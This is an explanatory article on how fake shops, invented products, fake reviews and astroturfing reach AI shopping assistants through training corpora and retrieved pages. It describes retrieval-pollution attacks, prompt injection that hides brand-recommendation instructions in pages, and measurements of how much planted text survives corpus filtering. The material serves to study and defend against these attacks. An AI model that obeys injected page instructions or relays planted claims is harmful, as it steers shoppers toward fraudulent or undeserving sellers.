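# Fabricated online commerce in web data and its effect on AI product recommendations

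## How an assistant arrives at a product recommendation

An AI shopping assistant is a language-model product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions about what to buy, usually after searching the web. Developers train the underlying model on web pages, and the assistant fetches more pages when a shopper asks something. The web also contains fabricated commercial content, which misstates who sells something, whether it exists, or who vouches for it. Examples include fake shops, invented products and planted reviews. Researchers have begun to measure how much this content can change what assistants recommend.

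When a shopper asks an assistant "which fitness band should I buy?", the assistant does most of the comparing and gives a short ranked list of products with reasons, often with a link to a seller. A search engine gives the shopper a page of links to compare.

### Use of assistants for shopping

Elon University's national survey of May 2026 gives the best independent figures for the United States. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of the 1,505 adults surveyed had used a language model in the past week, and that 76% of language-model users had used one for product research. Multiplying these figures suggests that roughly half of all adults use a language model for product research, though the 76% may include people who use one less than once a week. Although 66% of users said they compare answers with sources other than language models, 73% follow AI recommendations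 at least sometimes.

In a November survey by the National Retail Federation, a trade body, 49% of US holiday shoppers planned to use AI, which is close to that estimate (Zeller, 2026, *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season*). The share was 68% among Generation Z and 23% among baby boomers. These are stated plans, and other surveys differ widely. About a quarter of US adults said they used AI to shop in a July 2025 poll carried by Newsday. FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop* also cites a March 2026 survey by the software company Adobe that put the share at 39%. Wording probably explains much of the gap, since "using AI to shop" can cover anything from asking for gift ideas to choosing the final product.

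Some people also get AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots and 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

Click data is more reliable than survey answers. On Cyber Monday 2026, US retail sites received 91% more visits through links in AI services than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Those visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely a year earlier. These figures show the traffic's growth and its value to retailers, but not its size.

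### The first route: memory from training

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. During training, software runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Anything the model can later state about fitness bands without looking it up is a by-product of these adjustments, which leave no index the model could use to find the page behind a given statement.

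The training corpus, the body of text a model is trained on, consists mostly of web pages collected by crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save what they find. Developers run their own crawlers and also use public archives. The best-known archive comes from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has saved billions of pages since 2008 and offers them for free. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) traces the archive's role in the first wave of chatbots and finds that it supplied the vast majority of the training data for the original model behind ChatGPT. The archive is not a representative sample of the web. Its crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, some large sites block the crawler, and the archive holds far more English than any other language.

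Common Crawl deliberately does little curation. For example, its staff leave in hate speech because some researchers want to study it. Developers therefore have to clean the data themselves, removing duplicate pages, menu text and other boilerplate, pornography, and whatever else they judge harmful or useless. Baack called the popular filtered versions simplistic and said they left in many other kinds of problematic content. His account covers practice up to 2023, and by then OpenAI already gave no information about the training data of its GPT-4 model, so outsiders know less about current filters. Filters of the kind he described work on language and format. They don't check whether the company on a page exists, which is seldom possible to tell from the page alone.

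Developers call this first stage pre-training. A pre-trained model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so developers adjust it in a second stage, fine-tuning. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same question, and training then favours the kind of answer they rated highly. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to "which fitness band should I buy?" with a helpful-looking list. If the model has no web access, the names on the list come mostly from the corpus, where many pages mention those brands alongside phrases such as "best fitness band". The list cannot include a band released after the developer collected the corpus.

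Fractl's *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026) describes an assistant's memory as slow to change and biased towards whatever was covered most on the web. Fractl, a marketing agency, discloses that it sells tools for measuring how brands fare in AI answers.

### The second route: pages fetched at the moment of the question

Retrieval means fetching web pages when the shopper asks a question and giving them to the model to read. The assistant first turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "best fitness band 2026" and "fitness band battery life review". A search engine looks these up in its index, a regularly updated copy of much of the web, and returns a ranked list of results.

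That order, the search ranking, determines what reaches the model. Search engines rank a page by how well its text matches the query, how many other sites link to it or its domain, how recent it is, and many other signals that their operators keep partly secret. Site owners have tried to influence ranking for as long as it has existed, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the newer practice of writing or placing content so that assistants cite or recommend it. Both can be honest or deceptive. For example, GEO includes publishing clear specifications for a fitness band as its manufacturer, but also posting fifty invented reviews of one.

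The assistant takes a handful of pages or snippets from the results, called the retrieved set. Fractl found that recommendation-style answers cite five to nine sources. Software adds the retrieved text to the model's input along with the question, and the model continues from that input, predicting its answer token by token as before.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, write the chain down formally. Let *q* be the question and *W* the open web. A search engine *S* returns the *K* highest-ranked pages:

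*E* = *S*(*q*; *W*) = {*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ}

The assistant joins *E* and *q* into a single prompt, and the model produces a recommendation *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *E*, *q*). If an operator publishes a set of fake pages, the web becomes *W* ∪ *W*fake, and the search engine may return a different *E*. The search engine, prompt format and model stay the same, and the operator needs no access to them, only the ability to publish pages that rank.

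Commercial products add steps to this outline. When OpenAI launched a dedicated shopping mode in November 2025, it said that hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT to find and compare products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the mode asks the shopper about budget and preferences, spends some minutes gathering prices, specifications and reviews, and writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on practice tasks, to train the model to read trusted sites and cite reliable sources. The company also said that the mode avoids "low-quality or spammy sites".

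Some of the material comes from product feeds rather than ordinary web pages. These feeds are structured lists of items, prices and descriptions, supplied by merchants and data providers. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists such data and other third-party content among the inputs to a product recommendation. Once the shopper has picked a fitness band, ChatGPT may rank the merchants that offer it by availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. It may also show a summary of reviews from public websites. OpenAI does not verify those reviews or ratings.

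The same list of inputs includes "model responses generated by ChatGPT before it considers any new search results". Those responses come from the model's memory, so a single answer can draw on both memory and search. Training gives the model some idea of what a fitness band is, which features matter and which names are familiar. The fetched pages provide current products and prices, and in Fractl's tests they also provided nearly all the names in the answer.

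### How the two routes differ

A false claim on a web page takes months or years to enter a model's memory. A crawler has to find the page, the page has to pass data cleaning, and the developer has to train and release a new model. The same claim can have an effect through retrieval on the day it is posted. Luo and Chen cite a China Central Television broadcast of 15 March 2026 that exposed operators who planted fake reviews online and could get a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours.

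An error in memory lasts at least as long as the model stays in service, because deleting the original page doesn't change a model already trained on it. The page may also survive in an archive. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls available, so a developer can train next year's model on the website of a shop that vanished three years ago. An error in the retrieved set lasts only while the page stays online and keeps its rank. Once the host deletes the page and the search engine updates its index, later answers no longer draw on it, though the operator can put up another.

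The routes also differ in who can correct an error. Fractl calls memory impossible to edit, which is true in practice for anyone outside the developer. If a model misdescribes a fitness band, the manufacturer can publish better information and wait for the next round of training. The developer can retrain or fine-tune the model, or give it an instruction, but must first learn of the error. With retrieval, more parties can act: the page's author, the site that hosts it, the search engine, and the assistant's operator, who can exclude a domain. Merchants can correct their own details through a feed, although OpenAI warns that new prices or shipping terms take some time to appear in ChatGPT. Shoppers can report a wrong product through a menu.

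The openness of retrieval also helps honest sellers. If a small company launched its first fitness band last spring, a model whose training data ends before then can recommend the band only from a fetched page or a product feed. An assistant that refused to name any brand absent from its training data would exclude new companies along with invented ones.

### The contamination argument

From these mechanics follows an argument for concern, with four premises:

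1. People publish false commercial content in quantity.
2. Some of it reaches the training corpus or the retrieved set.
3. The model learns from it in training, or relies on it when it answers.
4. The model cannot reliably tell it from genuine content.

If all four hold, someone can steer recommendations towards products or sellers that do not deserve them, or that do not exist.

Because the second and third premises each contain an "or", the argument is two arguments, one for each route. Evidence for one does little to support the other. Finding a fake shop in a crawl does not prove that any model learned the shop's name, and a test in which researchers give a model a planted page does not prove that a search engine would have found that page. Fractl makes a similar complaint about its own industry. It separates four gates between publishing and recommendation: publication, survival into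 a corpus, a change in what the model knows, and use of that knowledge or of a fetched page in the answer. Fractl argues that most commercial visibility scores measure something near the last gate but are sold as measures of all four.

The routes also differ in intent. Luo and Chen distinguish training poisoning, in which an attacker writes material into the corpus to sabotage a model, from the pollution of web content, in which a commercial operator cannot write to the corpus and must rely on ordinary SEO. Fake shops can also enter a corpus because a crawler found them, even if nobody was targeting the model.

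The "quantity" in the first premise also means different things for a corpus and a retrieved set. A corpus runs to trillions of tokens, so a few hundred false pages about fitness bands are a tiny share of it, though possibly a large share of what it contains about one obscure brand. A retrieved set holds fewer than about ten pages, so a handful of false ones is enough to influence the recommendation if they rank high enough to be retrieved.

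The fourth premise is a matter of degree, and developers are working on it. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI ChatGPT Shopping Research Tool Asks You Questions First*, OpenAI's tool may treat experiences shared on sites such as Reddit as more trustworthy than paid marketing, but teaching the model to recognise genuine, unpaid reviews has proved difficult. Favouring these posts helps shoppers only if the people writing them are independent of the seller.

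Even a sound argument of this form shows only that steering is possible. How often it happens through retrieval depends on two rates. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which a planted page or text reaches the model. The fooled rate is the share of test cases in which the model recommends the fake brand. As a made-up example, suppose a planted page reaches the model in one run out of ten, and the model recommends the fake fitness band in half of those runs. The assistant then recommends the band in one run out of twenty. An experiment that gives the model the page directly has an exposure rate of 100%, so it would measure a fooled rate of 50% for the same assistant.

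## What counts as fabricated commercial content

Neither an exposure rate nor a fooled rate means much until someone has decided which pages count as fake. Fabricated commercial content can be false about four things:

- the seller, when someone has invented a shop or copied a real one;
- the product, when the item on the page doesn't exist;
- the witness, when a supposed customer never used the product or secretly works for the seller;
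- the independence of a judgement, when a company presents its own ranking as a neutral one.

A single page can contain several of these falsehoods. For example, an invented shop may also display reviews from invented customers.

### An example of each kind

C'est La Vie was an invented seller. According to its website, a couple named Eileen and Patrick had run the shop in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter for 29 years, but its returns address was in China. Experts judged that the photographs of the couple were AI-generated, according to the BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses*. Later advertisements announced that Patrick had died and Eileen was closing the shop with an 80%-off sale. Customers received goods they described as "lumps of resin" and "plastic junk". In May 2026, Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues identified dozens of similar retailers in *Visual investigation*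 for ABC News. These retailers used AI-made images of struggling family shops to sell clothing, jewellery and lamps.

A cloned store copies a real retailer's name and design to take payments or card details. The German security company Nebty found a cluster of almost 119,000 domains linked to such stores and named it DoppelCart. The stores copy the catalogues, branding and photographs of more than 44,000 brands, according to Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026). Their checkout pages send card numbers, and sometimes the one-time codes that banks issue, to the operators in real time.

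Invented shops can harm real ones too. Deanna Newman of Ontario founded C'est la vie Jewellery before the supposed Birmingham jeweller began using the name. In the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, she says she regularly gets calls from the other shop's customers complaining about the jewellery.

The clearest example of a false product is seeds for plants that do not exist. Sellers on eBay, Amazon and Etsy offer seeds for flowers that look like birds, butterflies or cat heads. 404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist* notes that the scam is older than AI image generators, which have made it more widespread. Other products exist but do not match their pictures. Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025) describes advertisements for coffee mugs apparently carved from amethyst and rose quartz.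 Buyers did receive mugs, but the glittering ones in the pictures did not exist.

Fabricated commercial content includes fake reviews. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Fake reviews* (2025), defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Someone who received the product as a gift can still write a genuine review, because the definition requires experience of the product, not a purchase. The definition also covers fake negative reviews, which a company may post to damage a rival.

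Astroturfing is paid or coordinated promotion posted as if it came from independent customers. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a service that advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". ReplyGuy searched for suitable conversations and posted AI-written recommendations from its own pool of accounts. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator showed off as examples.

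False independence is harder to define, because the author may sincerely believe the verdict. The software company Asana publishes a list of the best project management software and puts itself first. A similar list by another software company, Zapier, puts Asana second, and ChatGPT used both pages as sources for one answer. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, checked Google results for 250 "best X software" searches and found that 169 (67.6%) returned a list whose publisher ranked itself first. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation tools and publishes such lists itself. The practice is much rarer for physical goods. A recommended company's own list appeared among ChatGPT's sources for 34% of software questions but only 4% of product questions.

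### Honest optimisation and prompt injection

Generative engine optimisation counts as fabricated only when it involves one of the four falsehoods. For example, a shop that asks all its customers for reviews has not misstated anything.

CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* instead separates fake reviews from "synthetic content", which companies write mainly for AI systems to read. In one of its examples, a company posts a question on Reddit or Quora, then answers it from a second account and recommends its own product. This is astroturfing whether the company is writing for people or AI systems, because any reader would take the two accounts for two people.

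The same article describes a game-theoretic model by Liao Chenxi, Tony Ke and Xu Xiaoyan in which synthetic content can benefit a good product with few reviews and the shoppers who discover it. In the model, a complete ban on such content can therefore backfire, but allowing it harms consumers if low-quality firms sell very poor goods. Whether content is fabricated is thus a separate question from whether the product is good.

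Prompt injection differs from fabricated content in that it places instructions to the model in a page, such as an order to recommend a certain brand, often in text that human visitors cannot see. It works if the model follows text that it should have treated only as information. Fabricated content relies on the model accepting a false claim as true, and the same claim could deceive a person. An assistant that ignored every injected instruction would still read the false claim that Eileen and Patrick had run their shop for 29 years. Some pages use both techniques, and an experiment that combines them cannot show which one changed the recommendation.

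### Why "AI-generated" does not mean "fabricated"

"AI-generated" describes how someone produced a text, and "fabricated" describes whether it misrepresents the seller, the product or the people vouching for it. All four combinations occur:

| | Honest | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | A hair salon's accurate price page | A bot's review of a fitness band nobody has worn |
| Human-written | A customer's account of a purchase | A five-star review bought in a Facebook group |

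People often treat AI-generated and fake content as the same thing. The Ohio Attorney General's *Beware of AI-generated customer reviews* (2025) lists ways to spot "AI-generated (or fake) reviews", such as vague praise and a sudden flood of five-star ratings. Reviews that people are paid to write show the same signs. Some customers, including people writing in a second language, use AI to describe a real experience. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Amazon and Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, accept such reviews if the experience is genuine, whereas Yelp asks reviewers to write their own text.

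AI text is a poor test for fraud, because a rule that treated it as fake would affect small businesses most. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the known error rates of AI detectors. They estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% on the least linked, which include a German hair salon, a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

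### Hard cases

Suppose a manufacturer sends someone a free fitness band, and the recipient writes a truthful review. The CMA allows this if the reviewer discloses the gift and describes a genuine experience. If the reviewer hides the gift, the review may still be accurate, but readers will overestimate the reviewer's independence, so it counts as fabricated in the fourth sense. An assistant can create the same problem if it summarises a properly labelled review and leaves out the label.

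A drop-shipper takes orders for goods that another company stocks and sends directly to the customer. Many drop-shippers use the maker's photographs, which is honest as long as the photographs show what the customer will get, even if the same pictures appear on many other sites. A shop is being dishonest when it invents an origin. For example, the BBC reported that the UK's Advertising Standards Authority banned advertisements by Marble Muse, a Chinese clothing company that pretended to be based in London.

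A new shop with no reviews has made no false statement, but it lacks corroboration, meaning support from sources that do not share an author or an origin. Fraudulent shops are also usually new. *SCAMMAGNIFIER* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) traced the domains linked to fraudulent merchant accounts and found that 97.73% had lasted less than a year. This does not mean that most new shops are fraudulent. The same study flagged only about 4% of the newly registered shopping domains it collected.

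Assistants may already put such shops at a disadvantage. In Seer Interactive's *Study of 800K AI Responses*, brands without a Trustpilot profile had a median AI citation rate of 1%, against 53.5% for brands whose profile had 1 to 13 reviews. Seer, a marketing agency, advises brands to set up a profile, but the comparison cannot show that this would help, because brands with profiles probably differ in other ways, such as being better known.

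Finally, a company may rank itself first and state openly that it wrote the list, which is advertising that readers can discount. Allsopp says that Ahrefs discloses its role but that almost every other company writes about itself in the third person. A third-person list is a borderline case because a visitor to the site sees the company's logo at the top of the page, but a model that receives only a snippet may have no sign of who wrote it. A list that also claims to come from neutral testers is plainly fabricated.

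### How common fake reviews are

The best independent estimate of how many product reviews are fake comes from *Fake online reviews research* (2023), which the consultancy Alma Economics produced for the British government. It estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in consumer electronics, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors were fake. The researchers trained a model on reviews known to be fake because sellers had bought them in private Facebook groups, then applied it to 2.1 million reviews on nine shopping platforms. The most useful clue was whether a product shared reviewers with other products, since a small pool of people writes most paid reviews.

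Nobody knows which of the 2.1 million reviews were fake, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model generalises from the Facebook sample. The estimate covers reviews of products but not services. It appeared in April 2023, too early to capture much of the effect of ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022.

The Transparency Company, which uses its own software to detect fake reviews and so has an interest in the problem looking large, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It classed nearly 14% of them, or about 10 million, as likely fake, ABC News reported in December 2024. It was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million reviews. Even if all of these were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes.

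Platforms publish counts of what they remove. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. This count excludes the fakes Trustpilot missed, and it can rise because detection has improved, which is how the company explains a 53% increase in automatic removals.

The most ambitious recent study looks for the effect of AI on reviews without trying to label any single review. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They reasoned that if people use AI to write fake reviews, a cheaper or better model should change the reviews that are easiest to fake. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified when it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers therefore compared unverified reviews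 (*U*) with verified ones (*V*) in the seven days before and after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices:

effect = (*U*after − *U*before) − (*V*after − *V*before)

Subtracting the change in verified reviews removes anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday. After the releases and price cuts, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. They add that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise, in which case the remaining reviews would be misleading.

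The shift is statistically clear but very small, and the evidence that AI caused it is indirect. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more closely, but they found no significant change in similarity. Their method detects only sudden changes around particular dates, and they acknowledge that it cannot measure the total share of AI-written or fake reviews.

### How common fake shops are

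Bitaab and colleagues provide the best academic estimate for shops. Between May 2023 and June 2024, they followed a daily feed of newly registered domains, waited fourteen days for each site to go live, and kept the 1,155,237 that were working shops. Using a machine-learning classifier based on features such as page content, registration records and social media links, they flagged 46,746 of these shops (4.0%) as fraudulent.

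The team checked 1,000 of the flagged sites by hand and found 23 mistakes, so honest shops inflate the figure only slightly. Missed frauds are a bigger problem. The paper reports detection rates of only 59.3% and 23.25% for two leading tools, including the classifier used here, which suggests that the true share could be considerably higher. The estimate also covers only new domains. The share among all shops would probably be lower, since fraudulent sites disappear sooner than honest ones.

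Other counts are larger but have no comparable denominator. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues, 2025) analyses 692,865 fake shops that the Japan Cybercrime Control Center collected between May 2022 and December 2024. Two of the paper's five authors work for the security company Trend Micro. The center found the shops by visiting hacked websites that redirect people arriving from search engines, so the collection omits shops that attract customers in other ways. The 692,865 sites sat on only 105,286 domains, so counting by domain gives a much smaller total.

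Malwarebytes reported that the 118,787 domains in Nebty's DoppelCart figure made up 2.72% of the .shop addresses Nebty examined. Both companies sell security services. The figure covers one cluster of cloned stores under one domain ending, so it does not represent online shops in general. It is also based on technical features the sites share, which do not prove that a single group runs them all.

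Counts of fake shops can swing when one large operation starts or stops. Netcraft, which sells protection against such sites, attributes an apparent fall in fake shops in 2025 to the decline of a single large group, and adds that smaller ones quickly replaced it (*Inside the 2025 Fake Shop Shift*, 2025).

British banks recorded £118.1 million in losses from purchase scams in 2025, the highest figure yet, according to Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*. In these scams, buyers received nothing or something very different from what they expected. The total is another indication of scale, but it can't be converted into a number of shops, and it excludes victims who never told their bank.

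All of these figures describe the supply of fake reviews and shops, not how often an assistant encounters them. Many fraudulent shops attract visitors through advertisements instead of relying on search ranking. In data that Bitaab and colleagues obtained from an industry partner, 28.78% of visitors came through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and another 30% through advertisements on Google and Bing.

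### How generative AI changed the cost

Fake shops can be mass-produced without generative AI. According to the security firm SRLabs, the BogusBazaar network set up its shops semi-automatically with WordPress, which is ordinary website software. A core team ran the servers and wrote the software, and franchisees operated the individual shops. Language models and image generators made the content cheaper to produce, especially text that varies from page to page and photographs of people and products that don't exist.

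Reviews show most clearly how much cheaper fabrication has become. A seller who reimburses customers for five-star reviews gives away one product per review. By contrast, generating a thousand reviews with OpenAI's models cost about nine cents in March 2023 and less than three cents with GPT-4o mini in July 2024. These figures use the prices listed by Lerman and colleagues and the average length of the Trustpilot reviews in their data, which is 33 words or roughly 44 tokens. They exclude the cost of the short instructions. The text was already almost free when the study period began, which may be why the researchers found that new models, rather than price cuts, drove the change in ratings.

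The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that some subscribers to the writing tool Rytr had generated tens of thousands of reviews, some of them within a single month, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. That figure does not show how many reviews were posted. The FTC barred Rytr from offering its review-generating feature in 2024 but withdrew the order in December 2025, finding that the complaint had not established a violation, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports.

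The improved writing in fake reviews may matter more than their lower price. In an experiment with 4,900 British shoppers, Alma Economics found that well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% more likely to choose a product, while clumsy ones made them 5.3% less likely. Sellers who could once afford only clumsy reviews can now get fluent ones for almost nothing.

Other parts of fabricating a review or shop have eased much less. A fake review needs an account to post it, and marketers buy old Reddit accounts with a good reputation because moderators are less likely to remove posts from them. A fake shop that accepts payments through a service such as PayPal needs a merchant account, and the applicant must supply business details, identification and a bank account. Bitaab and colleagues found that ten merchant accounts handled payments for 54.55% of the 14,394 fraudulent domains they traced.

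## Fabricated commerce in training data, and what a model retains of it

Researchers have tested whether false text reaches the training corpus and whether a model learns from it, but mostly with planted comments, political propaganda and the names of real companies. They found that false text can get through data cleaning and that models retain traces of their training text. None of these studies shows a finished assistant recommending a fake shop from memory alone.

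### From web page to training text

A new shop that nobody links to may never enter Common Crawl's archive, because the crawler favours well-linked domains. When the crawler does visit a page, it saves the HTML source code that the server sends but does not run JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their text. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, looked up websites belonging to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media. The archived pages it checked contained no article text, because JavaScript loads the articles. A shop built the same way, whether genuine or fake, would leave an empty page in the archive.

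Most advertising is missing too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements; nearly all the slots were empty placeholders. Facebook, where many fraudulent shops advertise, blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, according to Baack. A fake shop is therefore more likely to enter the corpus through its own pages or people's posts about it than through its advertisements.

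Developers then extract plain text from the HTML and clean it. Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text survives this process. To avoid posting on live sites, they took archived pages with reader comments and replaced the comments with question-and-answer texts of about 38 words. They then ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI.

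| Step | What it tests | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Whether text belongs to the content of the page or to menus and code | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | Blocklisted addresses, page length, word length, share of symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filter | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Deduplication | Whether the corpus already contains the same document | No effect |
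| Quality scoring | Whether a small classifier scores the page above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |

Each percentage is a share of what was left after the step before. The rule-based, language and quality filters together let through 5.5% of the pages. Only 3.4% of crawled pages had comments in the first place, so the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is:

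*P*(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13%, or about one attempt in 750. It is still a larger share of documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). The estimate covers only comments on other people's pages, in one open pipeline for English text. Commercial developers may filter differently. Nobody has published the same calculation for fake shops, whose operators control the whole page.

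### Whether any step tests truth

None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. Graf and colleagues demonstrated this with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page carrying it passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the threshold. The researchers also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, but this did not significantly increase the share that passed. The filters passed 7.2% of genuine comments, about the same share as planted ones. Because the filters score whole documents, whether a short comment passes probably depends mostly on the page around it.

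Deduplication comes closest to catching a cloned store, because the clone repeats the real retailer's text. However, it detects only that two texts match, not which came first, so it may keep the clone and discard the original. It also misses shops whose operators use a language model to word every page differently.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used quality filters. FineWeb-Edu uses a small model trained to predict how a larger model would rate a page's educational value. The DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Developers judge the quality of the selected text narrowly, by training models on it and comparing their scores on standard tests, such as multiple-choice exams. A filter can do well by this standard without removing any invented jewellers, because the tests don't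 cover jewellers.

Some developers also ask a language model to rate pages for factuality. That could catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge, such as the one about gravity. It is much less likely to catch a false claim that a couple has run a shop in Birmingham for 29 years, because nothing in it is implausible. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about planted product comparisons, which are ordinary English sentences without the stray code or other debris that filters target.

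A newer way to clean training data is to have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose, but this can also make false claims better written. When Graf and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini, 65.3% of planted claims that one brand or product was better than another survived the rewriting, compared with 1.2% of planted gibberish. The surviving claims came out in the style of Wikipedia, as the researchers had requested.

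### How much of a corpus is commercial

Wettig and colleagues provide the best public breakdown of a cleaned corpus by type of page. Rule-based filtering and deduplication reduced their 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 200 billion. They then used a large language model to sort sample pages into 24 formats, and trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the whole corpus. The table shows the formats most relevant to commerce, before and after each of the two quality filters.

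| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Spam or advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| List article | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Product pages are the second most common format in the cleaned corpus, after personal blogs. The category is broad enough to include university course descriptions. The spam category covers pages stuffed with search keywords and pages with no apparent purpose, so a well-made fake shop would count as a product page, like the honest shops it imitates.

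Both quality filters removed most commercial text. Each kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15%. Given the shares in the table, about 4% to 5% of product-page text survived. The filters did not select against fraud, so they removed honest shops' pages in the same way.

The DCLM filter has the opposite effect on conversation. It raises the share of comment sections, which include discussion forums, by half and more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums such as Quora. Astroturfing appears in both. A company that wants to influence training data may therefore do better by planting forum posts than by setting up its own shop, at least where developers use such a filter. The shares don't measure how many of the posts are planted.

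### Small shops in Common Crawl

The cleaned corpus also depends on which shops the crawler visits, and this changed abruptly in late 2025. A former Shopify employee, who still owns shares in the company, scanned fourteen Common Crawl releases from January 2025 to February 2026 for shops that use Shopify's software. The software powers roughly 10% of US online retail, including many small independent shops. On average, about 5% of the archive's records came from shops that use it.

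From January to October 2025, each release contained pages from about 1.2 to 1.3 million Shopify hosts. A host is the part of a web address that identifies the site. More than 95% of the shops appeared under only one host. In November the number of hosts fell 59%, from 1,305,319 to 530,237. By February 2026 it was 451,255.

The archive as a whole shrank far less. Common Crawl (2025) reported 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts for October and 2.29 billion pages from 45.2 million hosts for November, a drop of 12% in pages and 4% in hosts.

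Most of the missing shops had not closed. The scan found about 768,000 hosts that appeared in at least two earlier releases but in none of the later ones. The crawler had stopped visiting 94% of them, and about two thirds of those were still working Shopify stores. Well-known brands mostly stayed in the archive, and 93 of 99 highly ranked Shopify stores appeared in at least one later release. The shops that remained also lost pages. About 52% of them had just one page in the November release, compared with about 15% in October. Common Crawl has not announced a change that would explain this, and the cause is unknown.

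The effect on models will probably be gradual, because developers also train on older crawls. Shops that opened after October 2025 are most at risk. If later releases stay this thin, many of these shops will be missing from future models' brand knowledge, which is the information a model can give about a brand without consulting web pages.

Thin coverage could also make fabricated content more influential. Suppose the archive once held 150 pages from a small jeweller and now holds one. If it also holds thirty pages about an impostor using the same name, most of the model's training text under that name is now about the impostor. Thin coverage can cause errors even without an impostor. In Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, models were worse at supplying web addresses for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands. Netcraft attributes this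 to models inventing more addresses for brands that are rarer in their training data, though it had no access to that data.

Nobody has counted the fabricated share of the shops in the archive. The scan searched for Shopify's software and did not try to separate honest sellers from fraudulent ones. Bitaab and colleagues' estimate that 4% of newly registered shops are fraudulent does not apply, because the archive is not a sample of new shops. A count would be affordable, since scanning all fourteen releases cost less than $200 in rented computing. Deciding which shops were fake would be harder, especially once the site and its registration records are gone.

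### Traces of web pages in released models

DFRLab tested whether archived pages had left traces in Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in a base version without fine-tuning. The researchers entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued it correctly. It reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. The model failed the same test on Reliable Russian News, a propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed that site from the training data, or the model may have been trained on it without memorising it.

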